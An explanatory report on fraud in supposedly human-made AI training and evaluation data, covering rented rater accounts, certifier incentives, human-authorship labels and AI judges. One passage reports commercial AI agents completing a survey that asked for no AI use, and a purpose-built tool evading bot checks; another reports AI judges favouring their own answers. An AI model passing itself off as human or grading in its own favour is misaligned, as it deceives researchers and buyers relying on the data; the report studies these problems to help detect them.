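*Reply to Westwood* (Rothschild, Barari and colleagues, 2026) objects that passing a survey's checks is much easier than staying on a platform undetected. A real cheat would need an account that passes identity checks, builds up a believable history, and doesn't behave like the cheat's other accounts. Westwood didn't test any of this, and generated most of the answers without using the part of the program that imitates a person at a keyboard. One of the reply's writers works for Prolific and another used to advise the company, so the reply has its own conflict of interest. It also complains that Westwood withheld the code, although Westwood's draft says that only the scripts for submitting answers are private.

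Ordinary commercial agents are less likely to cheat. In February 2026, Xu and Malkin asked three of them to fill in the drone survey. Google's Gemini refused all 90 times. One of the survey's three versions included a request not to use AI. Anthropic's Claude refused all 30 times on that version, and Perplexity's agent completed 7 of 30 attempts. Claude completed more than half of its attempts at the other two versions. Telling the agents to avoid detection made Claude and Perplexity less likely to finish. These refusals stop casual cheats but not someone who builds a tool for the purpose, as Westwood did.

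### Rented accounts and unqualified experts

Some frauds misrepresent which person did the work. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes a black market in accounts at Outlier, Scale AI's data-work platform, and at similar companies. People in low-wage countries use accounts registered to residents of richer countries, where the pay is higher, and share the earnings with the owners. Reporters posing as an account owner offered 40% of the earnings to whoever did the work, and six people in Kenya responded. One said a Canadian owner was already giving him 50%. On an account that pays $35 an hour, a 40% share would give the worker $14 an hour.

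The size of the market for contributor accounts is unclear because some sellers are frauds. One seller asked AlgorithmWatch's reporters for $70 for an account, then another $30, then $50 more, and never delivered it. Another contact said Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts. Outlier told AlgorithmWatch that it verifies every contributor's identity and promptly investigates suspicious accounts.

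The price of an account also affects whether automated fraud is profitable. At a profit of $1.45 a survey, a cheat who paid $70 for a working account would need to complete 49 surveys to recover the money. A platform that usually catches cheats before then makes the fraud unprofitable, even if it can't recognise every fake answer.

Scale has also faced accusations about the quality of its experts. *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into* (Landymore) summarises an Inc. magazine investigation into a Scale programme that supplied training data to Google from March 2023 to April 2024. Internal documents contained complaints about gibberish, wrong information and explanations written by GPT models. Former contractors said that nobody checked whether workers had the required degrees, and that some people returned after Scale had removed them. Supervisors were advised to use an AI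 detector, the opposite of the rule on the OpenAI project. Scale called the story inaccurate and said it removed spam before data reached customers.

Sometimes the supplier itself may mislead the buyer. Casilli, in *The Meta-Scale AI Partnership*, cites an investigation by the Kenyan outlet Africa Uncensored, which alleged that thousands of highly qualified recruits sat idle for months while people on minimal wages did the work. If a customer had paid for the qualified recruits, dismissing individual workers wouldn't solve the problem, because the supplier would profit from the substitution.

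### What each fraud gets past

These cases involve false claims about who or what wrote the text, the author's identity or skill, how much AI helped, and how much effort the person made. A check that exposes one kind of false claim may not detect another.

| False claim | Example | Checks it can get past | Checks more likely to catch it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author | A verified rater submits a chatbot's verdict | Identity and credential checks | Supervised work |
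| Identity or skill | Someone without a chemistry degree works on a chemist's account | Detection software; a single identity check at sign-up | Repeated live checks; supervised tests of skill |
| Degree of assistance | A writer has a model rewrite a draft but declares only spelling correction | Proof that a person was present and typing | Draft histories, combined with a clear limit on AI use |
| Effort | A rater clicks at random | Every test of human origin | Questions with known answers; comparison with other raters |

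The first and third rows are hard to separate. *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* distinguishes full delegation to an AI from partial mediation, in which a person still gives the answer but a chatbot influences it. A rater who reads a chatbot's opinion before choosing may sincerely believe the choice was their own.

False claims of human authorship can do more damage than their number suggests, because the judgments may no longer be independent. Suppose five people judge each pair of answers, and each is right 80% of the time. If they judge independently, the majority is right 94% of the time. If three of the five copy the same chatbot, which is also right 80% of the time, its answer is always the majority and accuracy falls to 80%, no better than the buyer would get from one rater. Checking individual raters against known answers would not reveal the copying,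 because each copied judgment is as accurate as an honest one.

The person who deliberately chose the worst answers made those choices without a machine, so a certificate of human origin would have been true. Penalties designed to take away a cheat's savings might not deter this person either, since finding the worst answer requires reading the answers and so saves little or no work.

### A label fraud in organic grain

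Buyers of organic grain face the same problem, because organic grain looks like ordinary grain. Randy Constant, a Missouri grain broker, was sentenced to more than ten years in prison for selling ordinary grain as organic. The Department of Justice's *Field of Schemes Fraud Results in Over a Decade in Federal Prison* (2019) puts the falsely labelled grain at more than $120 million. Pfankuch reports that organic grain can cost two or three times as much as ordinary grain. At those ratios, buyers paid $60 million to $80 million of that sum for organic status that the grain didn't have.

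The fraud lasted from 2010 to 2017 and affected products from eggs to steak, according to Global News' *Head of America's largest organic food fraud scheme sentenced to 10 years*. Constant pleaded guilty only in December 2018. Three Nebraska farmers who supplied him with non-organic grain also went to prison, as did a fifth man who grew some of it. Food fraud is common but rarely prosecuted, according to The Counter's *In the largest prosecution of organic fraud in U.S. history* (2019).

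In a separate case, an Iowa man received 33 months in prison after selling grain as organic despite using treated seed, which organic rules prohibit (Department of Justice, *Sigourney Man Sentenced to Mail Fraud and Defrauding the IRS*). An inspector who saw only the harvest would probably have missed the treated seed, just as a reviewer who sees only a finished memo may miss that a chatbot helped write it.

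Most differences between data fraud and grain fraud favour the cheat. Constant had to buy conventional grain, which costs perhaps a third to a half as much as organic grain, whereas a synthetic preference pair costs about 1% as much as a human one. Investigators can also check whether a farm sold more grain than its certified acreage could produce. The nearest equivalent for data is to compare output with hours worked, but a cheat can leave a work timer running while a model produces the text.

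Large frauds by one dealer are also easier to prosecute than thousands of small ones. A court can imprison a broker for a $120 million fraud, but prosecutors are unlikely to pursue a rater over a few hundred dollars of copied judgments. Constant's case is a closer match for a dishonest data supplier. He was convicted of wire fraud, which isn't specific to food, so a company that knowingly sold machine-made data as human might face the same charge. But a court would first have to decide what the seller had promised, and "human-generated" has no legal definition comparable to the American rules for organic food.

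### Why cheating pays

Piece rates, which pay a fixed sum per item, reward speed. A rater who earns $1.25 for a judgment that takes five minutes makes $15 an hour. If copying a chatbot's verdict takes one minute, the same rater can make $75 an hour, provided there is enough work. Hourly pay removes most of this gain, but some people may use chatbots mainly to avoid mental effort. The contractor who admitted using AI told Cox they needed "a little boost" and found no joy in the work.

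Time limits reduce what honest workers earn. If half of a rater's honest attempts run out of time and earn nothing, the average payment per attempt falls to about 63 cents, while a cheat who always finishes still gets $1.25. In 2023, Google's contractors had as little as three minutes to audit answers on subjects such as medication doses and state laws, according to documents described by Fortune (2023). In the survey by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, more than half of the workers with an expected time per task said it was often too short to do the task accurately. The survey also found that 87% regularly received tasks they weren't adequately trained to do. Workers who lack time or training may use a chatbot to keep their jobs.

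The threat of dismissal is weaker when work is insecure or a project is about to end. Mercor cut thousands of workers from one project, then rehired them for a similar one at considerably lower pay, Futurism reports. Honest work also sometimes goes unpaid. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* describes an Outlier worker in India who earned $20 to $30 but received none of it after losing the account over an alleged policy breach. It also quotes an estimate that 34% of working time on a data platform was unpaid, which would reduce a $15 hourly wage to just under $10 for each hour worked.

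It is less clear whether better pay would reduce cheating. Xu and Malkin paid the same rate on both platforms, so pay in their survey can't explain the gap between 8% and 84%. The platforms' recruitment, enforcement and habits may explain it, but the experiment didn't separate their effects. It also didn't vary the hourly rate within a platform, so it can't show how a raise would affect cheating.

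Asking people not to use AI may reduce how often they do. When Xu and Malkin asked Prolific participants to promise not to use it, the number of suspected AI users fell from four in 50 to none. A difference that large would arise by chance about 12% of the time, so the result is only suggestive. Xu and Malkin report that an earlier study, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023), found that measures such as disabling copy and paste reduced AI use without ending it.

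Technical obstacles can also replace one fraud with another. After Xu and Malkin disabled copying and pasting on MTurk, they estimated that at least 27.5% of participants still used AI. That figure isn't directly comparable with the earlier 84%, because they could no longer count pasting. In addition, 29% now gave useless answers, such as "yes" to an open question or "traffic jam" to a question about data policy. A buyer who measured only the amount of machine text would have counted those answers as an improvement.

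## Who certifies, and how certifiers fail

Audits deter cheating only if the certifier reports what it finds. Most certifiers take their fees from the sellers they check, so they have a reason to be lenient.

### Selling a certificate that reveals little

Lizzeri's *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries* (1999) studies a monopoly certifier that learns each seller's quality and then chooses what to tell buyers. Under a range of conditions, the certifier earns the most by revealing only whether quality meets a minimal standard. It can still capture a large share of the gains from trade.

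For example, suppose that 80% of the datasets on sale are human-generated and worth $1,000 each to buyers, and the other 20% are machine-made and worth $100 each. Buyers assume that any dataset without a certificate is machine-made. The certifier offers to certify every dataset for $720 each, without testing any. Certified datasets are worth $820 on average and sell for that price, so each seller keeps $100 after the fee. Sellers would get no more without a certificate, so they all pay. The certifier collects 88% of the sale price, and buyers learn nothing about which datasets are human-generated.

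An honest certifier could charge the sellers of human data $900 each and reject everyone else. This would also bring in $720 per dataset on average, but the certifier would have to pay for the tests.

With more than two levels of quality, a certifier earns less by reporting exact values than by certifying every dataset alike, even if tests are free. Suppose equal numbers of datasets are worth $100, $500 and $1,500. If the certifier reports exact values and charges one fee, its most profitable fee is $1,400. Only sellers of the $1,500 datasets will pay that, so it earns an average of $467 per dataset. If it certifies every dataset without distinguishing between them, it can charge all sellers $600.

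*Opacity and Honest Certification* (2013) argues that bribery doesn't undermine Lizzeri's result, because nobody needs to bribe a certifier that reveals nothing. But the result changes when sellers choose their own quality, as data sellers do. If every dataset passed, nobody would pay people to produce data, and the certificate would soon be worthless. The certifier therefore has to catch enough fakes to keep honest work profitable, though not necessarily as many as buyers would like.

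An honest certifier might choose a pass/fail label because it can attract more participants than a detailed one. In *Coarse Grades*, Harbaugh and Rasmusen compare two American energy labels. The voluntary Energy Star shows only that a product meets a standard, while the mandatory EnergyGuide gives its exact energy use. A manufacturer with middling results might refuse a voluntary label that published them. If a data certifier issues only a pass/fail label, a buyer could still ask it privately how many items it audited and how many it flagged.

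### Competition and reputation

Lizzeri also showed that competition between certifiers can lead to full disclosure. Dranove and Jin's survey *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (2010) reports less encouraging evidence. As the agency Fitch gained market share in corporate bond ratings, ratings became more favourable to bond issuers and less informative. Garages that test car emissions may pass failing cars to win repeat business. Competition worked better among firms that grade sports cards, where two entrants used finer grades than the established firm and market prices reflected the differences.

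Sellers can also shop around for a certifier, which can mislead buyers even when every certifier is honest. Suppose three certifiers each wrongly pass 10% of machine-made batches, and their mistakes are independent. A seller who submits a machine-made batch to all three and shows buyers only the passes has a 27% chance of getting at least one certificate.

Concern for its reputation keeps a certifier careful only if customers eventually discover its mistakes. Stock analysts' advice is easy to check against later prices, yet Dranove and Jin report that "buy" recommendations did significantly worse when the analyst's firm had a stake in the share issue. They also report that investors didn't fully allow for this bias. Buyers of human data may never find out whether a certificate was true, so reputation probably protects them less.

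Government inspectors don't depend on fees, but they may lack reasons to work hard. In more than 1,000 inspections of American nuclear plants, the chance of detecting a violation varied considerably and rose sharply after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979.

Local motor vehicle departments deal with lenient emissions testers by sending in anonymous test cars. A data buyer could similarly submit machine-made work to a certifier under another name. A certifier that catches 90% of fakes would pass 20 or more out of 100 fakes only about once in 500 trials, so a small test could expose a very lax one.

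Certifiers have some reason to be strict, since a certificate would lose value if everyone had it. Elfenbein, Fisman and McManus found in *Market Structure, Reputation, and the Value of Quality Certification* that eBay UK's "top rated seller" badge raised demand more in categories where few other sellers had it. The badge also helped sellers with short records more than established ones, so new data suppliers may have the most to gain from a certificate.

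A marketplace that sells both certificates and visibility can also profit from certifying bad content. *Selling Certification, Content Moderation, and Attention* (Bar-Isaac, Deb and Mitchell, 2025) models a platform that can tell good content from bad perfectly but makes more money by giving some of both the same certificate. This can help consumers, because the income from bad content makes it profitable to show good content whose producers can't pay much. A data marketplace might attract more small, honest suppliers this way, but a buyer who needs human judgments would have to accept some fake ones.

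### The auditor experiment in Gujarat

The best evidence that certifiers respond to how they are paid comes from Gujarat, India, where factories with high pollution potential had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. The safeguards were strict on paper. Auditors needed recertification every two years, could audit a factory for at most three years in a row, and could lose their licences for false reports.

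Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system in a two-year experiment with 473 factories. About half kept the existing system, in which factories chose and paid their own auditors. For the others, the researchers made four changes:

- They assigned auditors at random.
- They paid auditors from a central pool, at a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees (about $900). Factories under the old system paid about 24,000 on average, often less than an honest audit cost.
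- Independent engineers repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on accuracy, from 35,000 rupees for the least accurate quarter to 52,500 for the most accurate half.

Under the old system, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit. For particulates, an air pollutant, they reported 7% of factories as over the limit, while the share in repeat measurements was 59%. They reported 73% of factories as just below the limit (75% to 100% of it), but only 19% were in that range.

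The new system reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement didn't come only from selecting better auditors. The factories also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the dirtiest factories made most of the cuts.

The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. They argue that the changes support one another. A factory could bribe a randomly assigned auditor if there were no repeat checks, and an auditor with a reputation for leniency would still attract customers if factories chose their own auditors.

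A dishonest certifier can also weaken deterrence. About 44% of readings actually exceeded the limit, so the old auditors hid roughly two-thirds of violations. With an accurate check, a $2 price and a $3 fine, an honest data certifier would have to audit about 29% of preference judgments to deter cheating. If it hid the same share of the fakes it found as the old auditors did of violations, it would have to audit about 83%.

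Data buyers could copy most of the Gujarat design by paying certifiers from a common fund, assigning them to suppliers at random, and having a second firm recheck a fifth of the work. If the certifier's fee rose in the same proportion as in Gujarat and the second firm charged the same rate, a 10-cent certificate would cost about 22 cents. That is affordable for a lawyer's memo but would add noticeably to the price of a $1.30 label.

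Repeating the measurement is harder for data because nobody can go back to watch a person write, whereas an engineer can return to a chimney a week later. The second firm would have to examine the original recordings or plant fakes of its own. Gujarat's regulator could also order factories to take part, but data suppliers would join only if their main customers insisted.

### How credibility can collapse

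A certificate can lose its value even if the certifier's standards stay the same. Bichler and Gopal (2026), in *Certification under Cheap Generation*, show this for academic journals, which certify papers by accepting them. They define a journal's credibility as the genuine share of the papers it accepts:

*γ* = *N*/(*N* + *ψZ*)

*N* is the number of genuine papers submitted and *Z* is the number of worthless papers that reach reviewers. *ψ* is how often reviewers accept a worthless paper relative to a genuine one. When AI makes worthless papers easier to produce, *Z* rises, credibility falls and reviews take longer. Some genuine authors then submit elsewhere, which reduces credibility further.

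In Bichler and Gopal's numerical example, the volume of genuine submissions can be at most 1, and reviewers accept worthless papers as often as genuine ones. Genuine submissions fall to 0.97 when the volume of worthless papers is 0.1, to 0.73 when it is 0.4, and to 0.29 when it is about 0.68. A small further increase reduces them to zero. The collapse is stable because no author gains by returning first to a journal that accepts only worthless papers. If reviewers never accepted a worthless paper, extra submissions would cause delays but not this stable collapse.

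The same thing can happen to a certificate for data. Suppose 100 honest sellers each have one item to sell. A certificate would add $1 to the price if buyers knew that all certified items were human, and proportionally less if only a share *γ* are. Getting certified costs each honest seller between 20 and 80 cents, with costs spread evenly over that range. The number who find it worthwhile is then

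*N* = 100 × (*γ* − 0.2)/0.6

with a minimum of zero and a maximum of 100. The table shows what happens as the certifier lets more fakes through.

| Fakes certified | Honest sellers who stay | Human share of certified items | Honest sellers who must return together after a collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 100 | 80% | 9 |
| 40 | 76 | 65% | 18 |
| 50 | 50 | 50% | 34 |
| 51 | 0 | 0% | No number is enough |

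A 51st fake drives out the last 50 honest sellers. If the certifier then reduced the fakes to 40, the market would not recover unless about 18 honest sellers returned at once. A certifier that waited for clear signs of trouble might therefore act too late.

Data markets have some protection that journals lack, because cheats leave when the premium no longer covers their costs. The example leaves this out by fixing the number of fakes. Bichler and Gopal allow for it in an extension, but collapse remains stable there as long as some junk still arrives and gets accepted when the endorsement is worthless. A fee for each certified item would discourage these remaining fakes. An annual fee for each supplier would discourage them less, because a cheat who has already paid it loses nothing by continuing.

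A large buyer could also restart the market by promising to buy from the first 18 honest sellers who return. Journals depend on many authors and readers who would have to change their behaviour together.

### The human-made labels on sale

Most labels are for books, and they vary widely in how much checking they require. The Authors Guild, the largest American writers' organisation, offers a mark for books whose text a person wrote. It allows AI for minor uses such as spelling, grammar and research, according to the Guild's *Human Authored Certification*. The mark costs $10 a title and is free for members. Non-members must first prove their identity through an outside service, and all authors sign a licence stating that their books qualify, according to the Guild's *Human Authored FAQ*.

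The Authors Guild opened its Human Authored certification to members in January 2025 and to other authors in March 2026. By then, more than 3,000 authors had certified 5,000 titles, according to Literary Hub's *The Authors Guild is allowing more writers to certify their books* (2026). Publishers Weekly's *Authors Guild Opens Human Authored Certification to All U.S. Authors and Publishers* (2026) reports that each title gets a number in a public database.

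The Guild does not check the text before certifying it. Writer Beware's *Dear Author, Are You Human?* reports that the Guild's chief executive, Mary Rasenberger, said it would not be able to check authors' claims upfront and would rely on authors and readers to report fraud. But readers are poor at recognising AI-written text. Dibia (2026), in *Is This Book AI-Generated?*, cites experiments in which people recognised AI-written personal profiles only 50% to 52% of the time. Friedman, in *My Concerns About the Authors Guild Human Authored Certification*, worries that writers will falsely accuse authors they dislike.

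Other certifiers check more. Verify My Writing runs manuscripts through the detector Pangram and offers a seal to those that score at least 95 for human writing. Books by People, a British company, certifies whole publishers through human evaluation, text analysis and a review of their editorial process, according to Publishers Weekly's *Frankfurt Book Fair 2025* (2025). In a press release carried by AAP, Proudly Human, which calls itself an international certification body, compares its label to organic and fair-trade marks.

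Certifiers also define "human" differently. Authortegrity, a service its founder has put on hold, planned to accept any book that was at least 50% human-written. A developer that bought such a book as human text could receive one half-written by a model.

| Label | What the certifier checks | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Human Authored (Authors Guild) | The author's identity and signed statement | $10 a title, free for members |
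| The Authenticity Initiative | The author's pledge, social media presence and book listings | $50 a year |
| Verify My Writing | The text, using Pangram | Up to $90 for a scan, plus $10 for the certificate |
| Books by People | The publisher's editorial process and books | Free to apply, then an annual fee that depends on the number of titles |

These fees create different incentives. Verify My Writing earns most of its money from the scan, whether or not the book passes. Books by People charges only the publishers it approves, according to its *Become a Certified Publisher*, so it earns nothing from a rejection. This kind of arrangement failed in Gujarat, though that doesn't show that Books by People is lenient.

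No AI developer seems to have said publicly that it relies on any of these labels to choose training data. A developer that licenses a book can put the author's promise in its own contract, so a label based on the same promise adds little. Price is unlikely to be the reason, since $10 is only 0.2% of the $5,000 HarperCollins's licence brings in per title. Created by Humans comes closest to serving developers, because it combines authors' own statements of human authorship with collective licensing to AI companies.

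### Certifying rights instead of origin

Developers can apply for a certificate from Fairly Trained, but it covers their right to use the training data, not who or what produced it. Under the *Licensed Model Certification*, all the data must be licensed for training, available under an open license that permits training, in the public domain worldwide, or owned by the developer. The developer must also check its suppliers' rights to the data and keep records of the data used to train each model.

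Synthetic data is allowed if the models that generated it meet the same requirements. A dataset written entirely by a certified model could therefore qualify, while a human-written novel would fail if the developer had no right to use it. The certificate helps developers show that they trained lawfully, but it doesn't help them avoid machine-generated text.

Fairly Trained charges $150 to $500 for a submission and another $500 to $6,000 a year if it approves the application, depending on the developer's revenue. It earns $500 from rejecting one of the largest companies and $6,500 in the first year from approving it. A submission fee that covered the full cost of the review would reduce this conflict of interest, though small developers might find it hard to pay.

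### Labelling machine text

Some authors told Friedman that the Guild should not be labeling human-written work and that AI-written work should carry the label instead. The European Union and China have both chosen this approach.

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide generative AI to mark its output in machine-readable form, as far as technically feasible. Tools that only help with standard editing are exempt. Anyone who publishes AI-generated text to inform the public about matters of public interest must disclose its origin, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. Breaches can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The act set these duties to start on 2 August 2026, and EU negotiators later agreed to give systems already on the market a few more months to add the marks.

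China's rules on labeling AI-generated content took effect on 1 September 2025. They require visible labels on much of this content and hidden ones in the file's metadata. Online platforms must check for the hidden labels and tell users when content is, or may be, AI-generated. The rules forbid maliciously removing or forging labels. A provider can supply content without a visible label if a user asks for it, but the provider must explain the user's duty to label it and must keep records for at least six months.

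Both systems can help a developer remove machine text from a web crawl, but neither shows that the remaining text is human. A newspaper that reviews an AI-written article may publish it in Europe without a visible label, and copying the text can remove the hidden one. Dibia cites a study of 14,419 self-published novels in which books with substantial detected AI text sold well and none disclosed it. Labelling could help sellers who don't disclose AI text if buyers start to assume that unlabelled text is human.

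*Organic Websites* (Torrance and Tomlinson, 2025) proposes a single scale for websites, from entirely human-written through mixed to fully AI-generated, with owners supplying evidence. Private bodies or a federal department could run it. The scale would avoid treating all unlabelled pages alike, but owners would still have a reason to overstate the human share.

*When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?* (Wu, Zhang and Mehra, 2026) examines when a platform gains by requiring creators to disclose AI use. In its model, AI makes content cheaper to produce, but audiences value it less when they see an AI label. Creators caught concealing AI use lose trust and pay a penalty. Wu and colleagues find that mandatory disclosure raises the platform's profit only when the quality of AI content and the savings from using AI are both moderate.

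Suppose, for illustration, that AI halves the cost of production and matches human quality, and that the platform's detector is right 60% of the time. Without a disclosure rule, about 60% of creators use AI. A rule with a penalty just large enough to stop concealment reduces that share to 36%, and the platform earns about 5% more because fewer creators publish content that audiences discount. If AI content is twice as good as human content, even the best available disclosure rule reduces the platform's profit by about 7%, because labels make audiences undervalue good work. When AI is very poor, few creators use it, so a rule has little effect.

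In this model, disclosure always makes AI use more visible but always reduces creators' total profit. These results concern rules that a platform chooses for itself. A government might want disclosure even where it loses platforms money, for example because the government values transparency or wants to keep machine text out of future training data.

### Who is liable for a false human label

Neither the EU nor China has a special liability rule for false claims of human authorship, so liability depends mainly on contracts and general laws against fraud and misleading advertising. A supplier that promises a developer human work has normally broken its contract if a contractor used a chatbot, even if the supplier didn't know. Its position is stronger if it promised only to take reasonable steps to prevent AI use. In principle, the supplier could recover its loss from the contractor if the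 amount justified a lawsuit.

A certifier is most at risk of regulatory action when it promises checks it doesn't carry out. In 2014 the US Federal Trade Commission accused TRUSTe, which sold privacy seals to websites, of skipping more than 1,000 of the annual reviews it had promised, and the company agreed to pay $200,000. In December 2025 the European Commission fined the social network X €120 million, partly because people could buy its "verified" checkmark without a meaningful identity check.

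The Authors Guild promises less, so it is responsible for less. Under its licence, an author whose book doesn't qualify must stop using the mark and, if the Guild asks, tell distributors and customers. Writer Beware argues that such labels still mislead the public, because most people will mistake them for independent verification. The Guild also has to exercise some control over the mark's use, because American law allows a certification mark to be cancelled if its owner doesn't.

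Liability could make certifiers more careful, but few could afford much of it at current prices. Suppose a developer pays $13,000 for 10,000 certified preference judgments and later proves that 2,000 came from a chatbot. The developer has lost about $2,600, while a certifier charging 10 cents a judgment collected $1,000 for the whole order. The certifier would have to charge more, buy insurance or cap what it owes. Even a cap equal to its fee would give it a reason to look for fakes, if someone else could prove they were there.

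## Human data in tests of AI systems

A developer can check whether training data was useful by testing the model, but it has no equally simple way to check whether the test was sound. If machine-made work gets into a test unnoticed, every decision based on the score may be wrong. An item of verified human work is therefore often worth more in testing than in training, though tests need far fewer items. How much more depends on whether people write the questions, grade the answers, or do the task themselves as a baseline for the model. Some tests hardly need human graders, because software can run the code or check the proof.

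### People who write the questions

If a question writer secretly has a chatbot write a question and its reference answer, and the answer is wrong, models that make the same mistake score higher than they should. For example, if chatbots wrote 10% of a test's reference answers and a fifth of those are wrong, a model that makes the same mistakes gains 2 percentage points and a model that answers every question correctly loses 2. An expert can prevent this by checking the answers, even without knowing who wrote them, so correctness matters more here than human authorship.

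Human question writers also make many mistakes, as Humanity's Last Exam showed. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI released this test of 2,500 very hard academic questions in 2025. They offered question writers $500,000 in prizes, including $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions, and accepted only questions that leading models of the time got wrong. *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) reports that experts audited two samples of 200 questions before the release, and that the question writers could reply to objections.

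In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) later checked all 2,500 questions. They confirmed 668 as released, corrected 1,143, and couldn't resolve the other 689. Models scored 7 to 10 percentage points higher on the corrected test, and 30 to 40 points higher on questions where the original problem or answer was wrong. The auditors work for Alibaba, which has an interest in how its Qwen models score on such tests, but other reviewers had already reported errors. A certificate of human authorship would not have revealed any of these mistakes.

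Accepting only questions that models fail increases the share with wrong reference answers. Suppose authors submit 1,000 questions, 50 of which have a wrong reference answer. If models solve 80% of the sound questions, the other 190 are accepted. All 50 flawed questions are accepted too if no model gives the wrong reference answer, so the flawed share rises from 5% to 21%. The filter does help screen for human origin, because it rejects most answers that an author copied from one of the filtering models.

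Test builders still use such filters. For *EuroExec* (Arnal, Denfir and colleagues, 2026), 47 business experts wrote 413 questions based on cases from their own work, each with a checklist of points that a good answer should cover. If Claude Haiku 4.5 covered more than 60% of the checklist, the expert had to revise the question or the checklist. Passing this filter took about 30 attempts on average. Having to try that many times may tempt experts to ask another chatbot for help.

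### People who grade the answers

If human graders secretly copy a chatbot's verdicts, the test measures the chatbot's preferences, which people may not share. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models answer 620 questions from American physicians, then rank all eight answers to each question. Every model ranked its own answers higher than the other models did, by an average of 1.22 places. The answers weren't labeled with the model that had written them. In a separate check, adding those labels slightly reduced the bias.

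Averaging over all eight judges reduces this bias from 1.22 places to about 0.15. The remaining bias is somewhat larger if judges also favour models from the same company, as some studies cited in *Who Judges Matters* (2026) found. But averaging can't remove a preference that all AI judges share. Ansari and colleagues describe an experiment in which AI judges preferred AI-written clinical answers to human ones, apparently because of the AI answers' length and wording. Long answers still scored highly when the researchers paired them with unrelated questions.

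Whether an evaluator needs human graders also depends on what it wants to know. In EuroExec, two experts graded each answer, which took about ten hours per question for six models and more than 4,000 hours in total. DeepSeek v4-Pro graded the same answers and ranked the models in the same order, but it exaggerated the differences between them. It gave the best model 4.54 out of 5, compared with 4.14 from the experts, and the worst 2.72, compared with 3.04. The AI judge would have been enough for a buyer who only wanted the ranking, but a buyer who wanted to know whether the best model was good enough for the job needed the experts.

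The error may also differ from test to test. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) describes AI judges as avoiding extreme grades, the opposite of what DeepSeek did. In medicine, *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a comparison with clinicians in which the best of five AI judges reproduced human ratings on only some of eleven criteria. It recommends checking a judge separately on each criterion.

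Evaluators sometimes use model-made labels openly. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), experts scored 15 of 54 test cases, and a model calibrated against them labelled the other 39. The paper discloses this and warns that its agreement figures mostly measure agreement with a model. If a labelling company had done this secretly, its customer would have mistaken the result for agreement with people.

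### People as the comparison

Human origin matters most when a test compares models with people, because a machine-made sample of "human" work is useless for that comparison, however good it is.

*GDPval* contains 1,320 tasks that Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) collected for OpenAI from professionals in 44 occupations. The professionals had 14 years' experience on average and had to pass a video interview, a background check and a quiz. A task takes about seven hours. Other experts compare unlabelled work from the professional and a model. In 2025 the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the professional in 47.6% of comparisons.

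Models have improved greatly since then. In Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*, Claude Opus 5.5 leads Meta's Muse Wonder Full by 9 points, well within the margin of error. But these scores compare current models with one another, not with the professionals.

GDPval's vetting can't show that the professionals worked without a chatbot. Suppose 20% of the human work secretly came from the model under test. Ignoring ties, the model would win half of those comparisons. If it wins 30% of comparisons with genuine work, its measured win rate would be 34%, and if it wins 70%, the measured rate would be 66%. The fake human work makes people and models look more alike, whichever is better, and a larger sample wouldn't correct the error.

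A human baseline can also mislead when people did the work themselves. Experts wrote ideal answers to 33 EuroExec questions, and graders preferred these to all six models' answers 74% of the time. The experts' answers met the study's pass mark on 92% of the 33 questions, while the best model, Claude Fable 5, met it on 57% of the full set. This comparison probably overstates the experts' lead, because they had written the graders' checklists and revised the questions until a weaker model failed.

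Work reliably dated to before chatbots may provide a safer baseline. Models probably haven't trained on a consultant's 2019 report that stayed in the firm's files. The firm would have to agree to share the report, and the task would still have to make sense today.

### How a few human labels correct many machine ones

Testing one model on GDPval's 220 published tasks took nine comparisons per task, each lasting over an hour, or about 2,000 hours of expert time. An AI judge is much cheaper, and evaluators can combine the two through prediction-powered inference. The judge scores a large set of answers, people grade a small random sample, and the estimate is

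average judge score on the large set + average of (human score − judge score) on the sample

For example, suppose experts would pass 50% of a model's answers. The AI judge passes all of those, plus another 10% of all answers that the experts would fail, so its pass rate is 60%. On the sample, human scores average 10 points lower than the judge's. Subtracting 10 from 60 gives the correct 50%.

The combined method needs fewer human labels because it uses them only to estimate the gap between human and judge scores, which varies less than the scores themselves. Pass/fail scores with a 50% pass rate have a variance of 0.25. To get a standard error of 0.02, or 2 percentage points, an evaluator using only human labels needs 0.25/0.02² = 625 of them. In the example, the gap is −1 for 10% of answers and zero for the rest, so its variance is 0.1 − 0.1² = 0.09. The evaluator then needs only 0.09/0.02²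 = 225 human labels if the judge has scored enough answers to make its own average nearly exact. If the judge has scored 10,000 answers, the evaluator needs about 240.

The saving depends on how good the judge is. The figures in the table apply when the judge and the experts each pass half of the answers, machine scores are plentiful, and the evaluator gives those scores the best possible weight.

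| Judge's agreement with experts | Human labels needed |
|---|---|
| No judge | 625 |
| 68% | 544 |
| 80% | 400 |
| 90% | 225 |
| 95% | 119 |

Banerjee and colleagues' *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2, used as a judge, agreed with people in 68% of chatbot comparisons. Using it reduces the number of human labels needed by only about an eighth. Giving its judgments full weight, as in the simple formula above, would increase the number needed to 800. GDPval's automated grader agreed with experts 66% of the time, but the experts agreed with one another only 71% of the time, so better judges may not help much on such tasks.

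*Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026) sets out conditions for using the method. The sample that experts label has to represent the whole set, so an evaluator can't give them only the easy cases. The judge must not have trained on the same labels, or it will look more accurate than it is.

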